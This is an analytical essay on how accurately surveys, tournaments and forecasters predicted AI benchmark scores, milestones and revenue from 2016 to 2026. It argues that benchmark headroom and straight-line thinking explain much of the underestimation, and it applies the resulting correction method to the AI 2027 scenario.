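Prieto thought the results were consistent with AI advancing surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while public attention and practical effects lag behind. But if Prieto's doubts about the supercomputer rankings and paper counts are justified, the overestimates show only that forecasters misjudged the supercomputer industry and the academic calendar, which is no reason to expect slower AI progress. Another limitation is that most of the tournament's questions resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 had time to affect investment, research or public interest.

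Prize money did not produce good forecasts in the tournament. Metaculus' logarithmic score is zero for a forecast that spreads probability evenly, and rises with accuracy. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical and date questions on the site. Prieto couldn't tell whether the score was lower because the questions were harder or because the forecasters were less engaged. Accuracy did not depend on how far ahead a question looked or how many people answered it.

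When forecasts were too high, they were usually much too high. The true value fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than it fell between the 10th and the 50th, although with well-calibrated forecasts it would fall in the second range four times as often.

Prieto also scored 34 resolved questions from a series that Metaculus ran on its separate AI site in late 2019 and early 2020. The participants, a mix of Metaculus's best forecasters and AI safety experts, did much better, averaging 1.77 on the 11 numerical questions, and showed no bias in either direction. There were too few questions to sort by kind. Dillon's set included questions from the same site, and Prieto notes that the tournament review overlaps with the other analyses of Metaculus. All these results therefore come from one platform and partly from the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement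 among independent studies would be.

### The 32 milestones of 2016

The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, published in 2017, asked when 32 tasks would become feasible for AI. The answers are a rare case of AI forecasts that reviewers could score several years later. Alexander reviewed them in 2023 and found that the researchers had been too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about six others, and judged their overall view of progress "just right". They had predicted, for example, that AI would write a good high-school history essay by 2023. Only one milestone fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They were 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best human players at Angry Birds by then, but it had not.

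Six errors in each direction are weak evidence of balance, because a milestone can count as late only after its forecast date. By 2023, 11 of the 32 milestones had passed the date by which researchers gave them an even chance of being reached. AI had reached five of these and missed six. The six early arrivals came from the other 21 milestones, whose dates were still to come. If the list had included twice as many milestones with later dates, there would probably have been more early arrivals and no more late ones. The 11 milestones that were due are a fairer test, and they still support Alexander's verdict. If the forecasts were calibrated, we would expect AI to have reached at least half of the 11, and it had reached five.

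Levermore (2023) scored the same survey more formally. The survey's definition of "feasible" allows a lab a year to do the task, so Levermore used the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey and gave labs until February 2023 to show a result. The forecasts implied that AI would reach about nine milestones, and by Levermore's judgement it had reached ten. Levermore put the true number between 7 and 15, since some judgements were close and labs could have succeeded in private. Levermore and Alexander agreed on all 32 milestones except the history essay.

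The researchers' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. A second version of the analysis with the same date, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, gives 0.19. Levermore then lengthened or shortened all the forecast waiting times by factors of 1.2 and 1.5. Every change made the score worse in both versions, which is good evidence that the forecasts were not strongly biased toward being too early or too late overall.

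A Brier score of about 0.2 is less impressive as a measure of how well the researchers predicted which milestones would come first. Giving every milestone a 31% chance, the share that AI actually reached, would have scored 0.215. The researchers couldn't have known that share in advance, but their detailed knowledge of the field produced only a slightly better score. Their forecasts still did better than randomly shuffling their dates among the milestones, which scored 0.31 in Levermore's one trial.

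Levermore noticed that AI had moved faster than expected in text and coding and slower in games and robotics. Splitting the published list in two shows the size of the difference. The expected numbers are rough estimates based on the chances implied by the researchers' dates.

| | Milestones | Expected by the deadline | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games and robotics | 10 | about 4 | 1 |
| Language, code, images, mathematics and the arts | 22 | about 5 | 9 |

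As in Open Philanthropy's tournament, a good overall result came from errors that cancelled out. Poker was the one success in the first row. Some of the failures in that row may reflect a lack of effort more than a lack of ability, because few labs were trying to win at Angry Birds. Survey respondents predicted what would be feasible, but a reviewer can only see what someone has done, so forecasts for neglected tasks tend to look like overestimates.

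AI Impacts repeated the survey in summer 2022. Alexander's count of the new results could include only milestones that came earlier than forecast, because the earliest even-chance date in the survey was 2024. He counted nine, which seemed to overturn the earlier result. AI had reached three of the nine before the survey began, including poker in 2019, which the respondents placed in 2027. Perhaps they didn't know, or perhaps they assumed that a question about the future must concern something AI could not yet do.

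The other six give some real evidence. Respondents had put less than a 10% chance on nearly all of them being reached so soon. If they had given each of the 29 milestones still open a chance that low, they would have expected fewer than three to be reached within the year. ChatGPT reached five just three months after the survey closed, though the median forecasts for those five ranged from four to ten years. So the researchers did underestimate progress, but most of the misses came from a single system, which makes them more like one large surprise than five separate ones.

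Alexander also found that the typical forecast date had moved three years later in the six years between the surveys. Respondents were partly choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable, whatever the year of the survey. Someone who always says "six years from now" will look accurate if the milestone arrives six years after one survey, and far too cautious if it arrives a year after the next. The good score for 2016 could be partly due to this kind of luck.

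### Benchmarks and the 2022 tournament

Forecasts of benchmark scores in the early 2020s erred more consistently. From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to forecast AI scores on tests such as MATH, a set of competition-style math problems. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and the true scores fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind made the largest errors, while Metaculus users and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters still underestimated the scores.

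The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began in June 2022, gave a similar result. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
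| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these figures are the chances each group gave of results at least that good, a calibrated group's figures would average about 50% over many questions. Every figure in the table is lower, so both groups underestimated progress on all four measures, superforecasters more so.

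The surprisingly-early bias affects the olympiad result. Participants forecast the year AI would win gold, and the question was resolved by 2025 only because AI won early. Without the olympiad result, the averages rise to 12.2% and 30%, which are still far too low. The evidence on the other three tests is sound, but they all measured the same generation of large language models. Two of them, MATH and MMLU, also appeared in Steinhardt's contest.

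Participants overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

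That helps explain why the two groups' overall accuracy was nearly identical. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. A reader who saw only the AI questions would conclude that the experts were clearly better forecasters, while one who saw only these two climate questions would prefer the superforecasters.

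Individual superforecasters and experts in the tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the mix of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Predicting no change works very well on such questions, but it would have done terribly on the three language-model benchmarks, where scores rose even more than the experts expected. The no-change rule's good overall record is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on a set of AI benchmarks.

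Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that they beat the trend. Participants' short-run accuracy was not clearly related to their views on long-term risks.

### Forecasts for 2025

The forecasters in the AI Digest survey, who mostly expected rapid progress, did much better on benchmarks. The figures below come from Epoch AI. The last column gives the median forecaster's expected rise as a percentage of the actual rise, so 100% is a perfect forecast and a lower figure is an underestimate.

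| | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome | Expected rise as a share of actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
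| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 661% |

Forecasters underestimated scores on four of the five benchmarks, though only trivially on two of them. They overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified. The underestimate on RE-Bench may be larger than it appears, because the final score came from one model on five of the seven problems, and newer models might have done better.

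The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast is also partly a coincidence. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. The combined median was almost exactly right because it mixed the two groups. With a different opening date, the survey would have shown an underestimate or an overestimate.

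Forecasters underestimated revenue more than anything else. The survey had given them an old figure for OpenAI, from August 2024. The true starting point was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that even the more ambitious respondents, who expected revenue to triple, would have forecast only $19.2 billion from that base. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold, so the old figure explains a small part of the error.

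The forecasters overestimated public concern more than anything else. They expected AI to become a political issue much faster than it did, although Epoch AI suspects that many just picked a round number such as 1% or 2%. The last column exaggerates the error because the percentages are so small. The forecast was off by less than one and a half percentage points.

The three answered questions about OpenAI's risk ratings all resolved "yes". The median probabilities were 65% for models' ability to act on their own, 60% for cybersecurity, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. These average 52%, so forecasters underestimated how many ratings would rise. But three "yes" answers are not very surprising at those odds, since they would occur about 12% of the time if the events were independent. A rating reflects the company's judgement about its own models as well as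 what the models can do.

On each question, more than a hundred respondents also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The range contained it for about 87% of respondents on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 70% on Cybench and 58% on revenue. Apart from revenue, these figures are reasonably close to 80%. That is a better result than on Dillon's numerical questions, where nearly every outcome fell outside the middle half of the forecast. But all the respondents to a question were forecasting the same outcome, so the survey tested their ranges against only seven outcomes.

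### The newest scores, from 2026

LEAP's experts made much larger errors on benchmarks. Their median forecast for the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030 was 33%, but Todd reports that AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Later results cannot make this forecast correct, because the best score so far cannot fall.

Scores on FrontierMath also rose faster than forecast. In August 2025, Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

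The panel came closer on METR's time horizon. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long software tasks take human experts, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panelists to forecast the longest horizon any model would achieve by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Three days before it closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's forecast and was within 25 minutes of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

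Forecasts about business and daily use missed in the same direction, but by less. Todd writes that most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. By July, AI companies' revenue had already passed what superforecasters expected for the end of 2026. Even the "AI 2027" scenario, written to show unusually rapid progress, gave the largest AI company yearly revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. But forecasts that AI would have little effect on employment and economic output have held up so far.

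LEAP's questions about 2026 cannot be fully counted until January 2027, but the two benchmark results are large enough that the delay makes little difference to them.

FrontierMath forecasts also show that only some forecasters underestimate progress on benchmarks. The small group that answered the Metaculus question about the best score in 2025 had a median of about 66% at one point. The AI Digest respondents said 40%. Most LEAP panelists, who answered months later, expected less than 32% a full year after that. The outcome was 40.7% by Epoch AI's count, so the Metaculus group overestimated progress, the AI Digest respondents were about right, and most LEAP panelists underestimated it. The comparison is rough because the groups forecast at different times and Metaculus may count scores differently.

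### Direction of error by kind of question

| Kind of question | Direction of error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Mostly underestimated | Open Philanthropy's tournament, Steinhardt's contest, the 2022 tournament and LEAP. The AI Digest survey was mostly close, with one clear underestimate and one mild overestimate |
| Milestones in language, code and images | Underestimated | The 2016 researcher survey and its 2022 repeat |
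| Milestones in games and robotics | Overestimated | Ten items in the 2016 survey |
| Developments with a deadline under a year away | Overestimated | Dillon's 41 yes-or-no questions |
| Computing power and number of papers | Overestimated | Open Philanthropy's tournament |
| AI companies' revenue | Underestimated | The AI Digest survey, LEAP and "AI 2027" |
| AI use at work | Slightly underestimated | One LEAP question |
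| Employment and economic output | About right so far | Todd's summary of several forecasts |
| Public concern | Overestimated | One question in the AI Digest survey |

The best-supported pattern is that forecasters underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. It appears in four sets of questions written by different people and answered by forecasters ranging from Metaculus users to academic experts, and it lasted from before ChatGPT until 2026. The four sets are not fully independent, since some use the same tests and all depend on the progress of a few leading models. The AI Digest survey shows that the pattern has exceptions, at least among people who already expected rapid progress.

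Revenue forecasts have been too low in consecutive years, but they concern the same few companies during a single boom. The evidence that forecasters overestimated computing power and papers comes from one tournament, and Prieto doubted that some of those measures were relevant. Dillon's yes-or-no questions are more numerous, but all covered less than a year, and the pattern would have disappeared if a few answers had been different. The results for public concern and AI use at work each come from a single question.

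The table leaves out overconfidence because it isn't a bias towards faster or slower progress. Forecasters were severely overconfident on Dillon's 16 numerical questions, where nearly all the outcomes fell outside the middle half of the forecast distribution, some above it and some below. Widening the distributions would have helped those forecasters more than shifting every distribution in one direction.

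## Why benchmark questions may show more underestimation

Forecasters have underestimated AI's benchmark scores in one question set after another, while their errors on other topics have included both overestimates and underestimates. One possible reason is that researchers build benchmarks so that scores start low and have plenty of room to rise. The rival explanation is that forecasters underestimate AI progress in general, and benchmarks just make the error easy to measure.

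### Tasks that current systems fail

If every AI system passes a test, the test can't show which system is better. Benchmark designers therefore look for tasks that the best current systems fail. This creates headroom, the gap between the best current score and the highest possible one.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, is an extreme case. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain how they built the set in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Contributors first tried each question on several leading language models, and the organisers rejected any that the models answered correctly. On multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 produced questions that met these criteria. Reviewers with graduate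 degrees then narrowed these down to 6,000 candidates and finally to the published set. A $500,000 prize fund gave contributors a good reason to look for questions the models would get wrong.

At launch, scores ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 8.5% for DeepSeek R1. The organisers note that the low scores are partly by design. GPT-5, released later, scored 25.3%.

Some of the early rise in scores on a benchmark like this may not be progress. Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly 30% of the time. It has a 70% chance of failing the entry check, and if it fails, the question stays in. The same model, without improving, will then get the question right in 30% of later attempts. The organisers saw this happen on a small scale, and they warn against reading much into small changes near zero.

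Mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems to be hard even for specialists, which left models room to improve. According to systems-analysis.ru, a second mathematician reviewed each problem without knowing who wrote it, and checked that it was correct and original and had only one answer. The best models solved under 2% of the problems at launch, according to the abstract quoted in Mantic's *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* By September 2026, the best score on the three main tiers was 94%, as Todd reports. That month AI also solved the last remaining problem in Tier 4, the hardest set, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Each Tier 4 problem has therefore been solved at least once, though not necessarily by one model in a single run.

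### Why straight-line forecasts go wrong

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. If a benchmark has a few easy tasks, many of middling difficulty and a few very hard ones, steady improvement in AI will raise the score slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A common formula for such a curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *bt*))),

where *p* is the score as a fraction of the maximum, *t* is time, and *a* and *b* set the starting point and the speed. The odds of success, *p* / (1 − *p*), grow by the same factor every year, but the score itself rises at a rate of *bp*(1 − *p*). That rate is almost 13 times as high at 50% as at 2%.

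The score on the invented benchmark below starts at 2%, and the odds of a correct answer grow about 4.5-fold each year. Each year the forecaster assumes that the score will rise by as many points as it did the year before, up to a limit of 100%.

| Year | Score | Straight-line forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | | |
| 1 | 8% | | |
| 2 | 29% | 15% | 14 points too low |
| 3 | 65% | 50% | 15 points too low |
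| 4 | 89% | 100% | 11 points too high |
| 5 | 97% | 100% | 3 points too high |

The four forecasts are 4 points too low on average. If question writers stopped asking about the benchmark after year 3, the average would be about 15 points too low, even though the forecaster's method never changed.

Headroom causes this error only when combined with a bad habit, such as thinking in percentage points instead of odds. Anyone can see that a benchmark's score is low, so a forecaster who made full use of that information would be right on average. Todd admits to thinking in points and says he should have treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 20%. That is roughly correct for low scores, since the odds about double in both cases.

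Forecasters who know about S-curves may still not know where on the curve a benchmark is. According to Murphy and colleagues, when the best FrontierMath score was 19%, some LEAP panelists cited the S-curve as a reason to expect faster gains, while others cited it as a reason to expect slower ones because they thought the steep part was already over.

The choice of curve greatly affects forecasts of FrontierMath scores. The best score rose from about 1% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025. A straight line through those two points gives 37% for December 2025 and 55% for September 2026, while an S-curve gives 54% and 92%. The actual scores were about 41% and 94%, so the straight line was closer after four months, but the S-curve was far closer after 13. Two points are very little to fit a curve to, and Epoch AI corrected many of the problems in between, so the S-curve's close match in September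 2026 is partly luck.

Low starting scores also make underestimates larger than overestimates. If the record is 7% and someone forecasts 13%, the forecast can be at most 6 points too high, because the record can't fall, but it can be up to 87 points too low. A few large underestimates can therefore dominate the average error in points, even among forecasters who are too low only half the time.

### After a benchmark is chosen

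Once a benchmark becomes well known, AI companies work to raise their scores on it. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, first in its announcements of new models, and that some people's job is to raise the score. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. This attention can make a score rise faster than AI's ability on similar tasks that nobody is targeting. Someone who forecasts the score from AI's general ability will then guess too low.

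Forecasters can allow for this, but they may misjudge how much effort companies will make. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey expected heavy optimisation on SWE-bench Verified, and the median forecast was too high. On Cybench, the hacking benchmark, many respondents thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, and the median forecast was 20 points too low. LEAP panelists disagreed about whether companies would put effort into mathematics. One wrote, "I don't think current companies are focused on solving math."

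When the best systems get nearly everything right, a benchmark is saturated and no longer useful for comparing them. Humanity's Last Exam was built partly because leading models were already scoring over 90% on MMLU, an older set of exam questions. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes the replacement that Epoch AI introduced as FrontierMath became saturated. It consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still unsolved in August 2026, which AI must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. Question writers who move to the newest benchmark return to the bottom of the curve each time, so the record contains many forecasts from the stretch where straight-line forecasts are too low and few from the stretch where they are too high.

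Benchmarks can also change while people are forecasting scores on them. In June 2026, Epoch AI fixed or removed 147 of the 350 FrontierMath problems, or 42%. Metaculus annulled the Tier 4 part of *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, which asked about scores before September 2026. The June revision may have been the reason. If the Tier 4 forecasts were too low, the annulment removed an underestimate from the record.

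### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt's contest is an early example of forecasts made while scores were still at the bottom of the curve. In August 2021, his research group chose four benchmarks and asked forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score on each by the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes. Steinhardt had helped create two of the four, MATH and MMLU.

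Researchers designed MATH and MMLU to be hard for the models of the time. When MATH came out in early 2021, the best model scored about 7%. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, quotes a warning from MATH's creators that larger models alone would not bring much progress. On MMLU, the best model initially scored 44%. Random guessing scores 25%, so that model was only a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

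| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

Forecasters had considered a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. The 50.3% result appeared on the day the forecasts fell due, so a delay of one day would have made the error smaller. Hypermind also limited how wide a forecast distribution could be, which made unexpected results look even less likely. But Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Steinhardt paid for a separate forecast without that limit, gave about a 25% chance of a score above 50% in 2026, four years after the actual result. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the Hypermind forecasters did.

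Both large misses were on tests of language models. The altered images also had headroom, but forecasters expected too much progress on them, so headroom does not guarantee an underestimate.

In mid-2022, Steinhardt forecast the scores for the following summer. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. He may have learned from the first year. The task was also different, because neither score was still at the bottom of the curve.

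### The LEAP forecasts

The table gives the median LEAP expert's forecasts.

| Measure | Record when the panel answered | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, three main tiers | 19% | 31% by end of 2025, 55% by 2027, 75% by 2030 | 40.7% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard section | about 7% | 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours by end of 2026, 8 hours by 2030 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

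Experts only modestly underestimated the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025, which was just below the median expert's 75th percentile of 41.3%. They underestimated later progress much more. By September 2026, the score had passed 93%, the median expert's 75th percentile for the end of 2030. Members of the public expected only 50% by the end of 2030. Todd's review cites the panel's forecast of 32% as one for the end of 2026, but the panel forecast scores for 2025, 2027 and 2030. His date makes the panel look about a year more pessimistic than it was.

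The official result for 2027 could still be lower than 94%. Under LEAP's rules, if Epoch AI changes the original problems, the organisers must try to have AI systems tested on the old version. An early check of 35 problems found two with wrong official answers, for which a correct solution earns no credit, and six that lacked necessary assumptions. The highest achievable score on the old version may therefore be well below 100%.

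The LiveCodeBench Pro result depends on very few problems. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the hard section had 15 problems at the time, and that the four leading models had each solved only one. GPT-5.2 then solved five, or 33%, soon after the survey closed. Since the question is about the best score by any model, luck pushes the result up. If ten models each had an independent 20% chance of solving any given problem, the best of them would have an 83% chance of solving at least five. It would have only about a 4% chance of solving at least eight, a score of 53%, so luck could account for part of the rise but not most of it.

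METR's time horizon has no fixed ceiling, so the S-curve does not explain errors on it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert thought the record would more than double in the last eight months of 2026. The median expert forecast for reaching eight hours was 2030, so another increase of that size would take three or four years. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028 and the public by 2037. These are medians of separate questions, so they don't describe any one person's view, but they suggest that many experts expected a sharp slowdown. People who expect a slowdown that doesn't come will underestimate progress on any measure, whether or not it has a ceiling.

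### Headroom or general underestimation?

If headroom and straight-line thinking explain the record, forecasts should be too low when scores are near the bottom of a benchmark, too high when they are near the top, and show no consistent error on measures chosen for reasons other than AI's poor performance. If forecasters underestimate AI in general, their forecasts should be too low in all three cases.

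| Measure | Headroom predicts | General underestimation predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks with low scores | Too low | Too low | Mostly too low |
| Benchmarks with high scores | Too high | Too low | Too high on SWE-bench Verified |
| AI companies' revenue | No consistent error | Too low | Too low |
| Share of work assisted by AI | No consistent error | Too low | Level too low, growth too high |
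| Famous old mathematics problems | No consistent error | Too low | Far too low |
| Games and robotics in 2016 | No consistent error | Too low | Too high |

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark in the AI Digest survey that started in the upper half of its range, and the only one on which the median forecast was too high. That fits the headroom explanation, although with five benchmarks there was a one in five chance of such a match by coincidence. Other forecasts do not fit it. The small Metaculus group's FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was about 25 points too high. Those forecasters had just seen the big jump from o3 and may have expected another like it.

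The revenue of AI companies is the clearest evidence that headroom is not the whole explanation. Nobody chose revenue as a question because AI was bad at it, and it has no ceiling at 100%. Straight-line thinking is not the cause either, since even the AI Digest respondents who expected revenue to triple guessed too low. Forecasters also underestimated spending on AI. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only $100–180 million, according to Planned Obsolescence. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reports that AI companies were already earning enough by 2023 to pay for runs of over $100 million.

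The question about the share of work assisted by AI is weak evidence for either explanation, because the share in 2024 is so uncertain. Most LEAP panelists expected the share to double, from the 2% that the organisers had given them for late 2024 to 4% by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%, so their forecast was too low. But the 2% came from an early version of a study, and the revised version put the late-2024 share between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. From that midpoint, the share grew by only about 40%, so the panelists probably overestimated the growth.

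Mathematicians posed the famous open problems long before anyone thought of testing AI on them, and the 2054 forecast for solving one was far too late. Yet these problems do have a kind of headroom, because they became famous after people repeatedly failed to solve them. Regression to the mean, which makes remote-looking milestones arrive early, could explain an error of a few years, but probably not one of almost three decades. AI also reached less famous goals early. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, and in the summer it judged this prediction wrong, though the case was less clear on closer inspection.

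Neither explanation is enough on its own. General underestimation can't explain robotics, where AI progressed more slowly than researchers expected, or the results of forecasters who were already very bullish. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their "AI 2027" scenario. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%. The original estimate also rises to 75% if each prediction, rather than each category, gets equal weight.

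Two errors probably overlapped. Forecasters misjudged the shape of benchmark curves, and from 2024 many also missed a real acceleration in language models and the business built on them. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the recent faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. The faster trend continued. A single mistake of this kind would produce underestimates of FrontierMath, time horizons and revenue at once, so the three are not fully independent evidence of a lasting bias. Nobody knows how much each error contributed, because no one has asked the same forecasters about a random sample of benchmarks at every stage of the curve.

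### Real errors and representative ones

Forecasters who underestimated how well AI would do on a benchmark were not necessarily equally wrong about the rest of AI.

The evidence for the first claim is strong. Leaked answers could inflate a score, but FrontierMath's problems are mostly private, and AI has also solved open problems, which had no answers to leak. Epoch AI's *AI in math* also reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, with 6% crediting it with a substantial research contribution. Some of the increase may come from authors becoming more willing to admit using AI. Still, the benchmark was a fairly good guide to mathematics as a whole. Todd's own forecasts for mathematics were too low partly because he had expected a wider gap between solving problems with known answers and finding new ideas.

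Benchmarks have been a poorer guide to ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results. This shows that a forecaster could greatly underestimate benchmark scores and still be right about what AI can do in an office. It doesn't show whether people had expected too much or too little, because Hong did not compare the results with earlier forecasts.

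Forecasters treat some benchmarks as poor evidence about wider change. METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast. Learning that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects would raise the median estimate to 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. Learning that AI had beaten people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would make little difference, since many already expected this to happen by 2027.

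Nardo argues that people with good records of forecasting AI earned them mostly on technical questions, where extending a trend often works, and that their forecasts of politics, the economy and culture have been worse. Nardo's example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote before "AI 2027". It correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents, but most of its political and cultural predictions failed. One scenario by one author is limited evidence. Still, those failures were not simply cases of expecting too little change, so raising every forecast by the typical benchmark error would not have fixed them.

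## Can errors on scored questions correct forecasts of transformative AI?

The simplest way to recalibrate a forecast date is to multiply the forecast wait by the ratio of actual to forecast waits in the scored record:

corrected date = date of the forecast + *r* × forecast wait,

where *r* is the average actual wait divided by the average forecast wait.

Suppose that in 2026 someone expects transformative AI in 2040, 14 years away. If milestones in the record took half as long as forecast, *r* is 0.5 and the corrected date is 2033. If they took 50% longer than forecast, *r* is 1.5 and the corrected date is 2047. Forecasters have erred in opposite directions on different kinds of question, so a record made up mostly of language and coding milestones would give a ratio below 1, while one made up mostly of games and robotics would give a ratio above 1. The choice between these two question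 sets could move the corrected date by 14 years, the full length of the original forecast.

Leaving out pending questions can also distort the ratio. In the earlier example of 100 milestones with a median wait of 10 years, 13 had happened after two years, and these had taken about one year on average. A reviewer who used only those 13 would get a ratio of 0.1 and cut the 14-year forecast to 17 months, even though every forecast in the example was perfect. It is safer to compare how far events have moved by now with how far they were forecast to move. If events run at a fraction *p* of the forecast pace, waits are 1/*p* times as long as forecast.

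### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project, which published the "AI 2027" scenario in April 2025, has used this method on its own work. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding at the leading AI company during 2027 and far exceeds human abilities by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo describe four steps: write a detailed trajectory, wait, check whether events are roughly following it and how fast, then speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match.

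In February 2026 they put the pace at about 65%. The start of 2027 was 21 months after publication, and 21 divided by 0.65 is 32, so the takeoff would start in December 2027. The end of 2027 was 33 months away, which becomes 51, so the takeoff would end in mid-2029. Other ways of averaging the same evidence give other dates:

| Average | Pace | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over categories of prediction | about 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
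| Mean of single predictions | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of single predictions | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule, so counting every prediction equally gives a faster pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories because they consider computing power less central to how fast AI is advancing. That choice is reasonable, and it made their own scenario look less accurate, but it moved the projected end of the takeoff by six months to a year.

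Individual measures varied much more. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but Lifland and Kokotajlo found that it had reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the way to the predicted score. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. For METR's time horizon, the ratio depends on which forecast the grader counts. The horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory from the group's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

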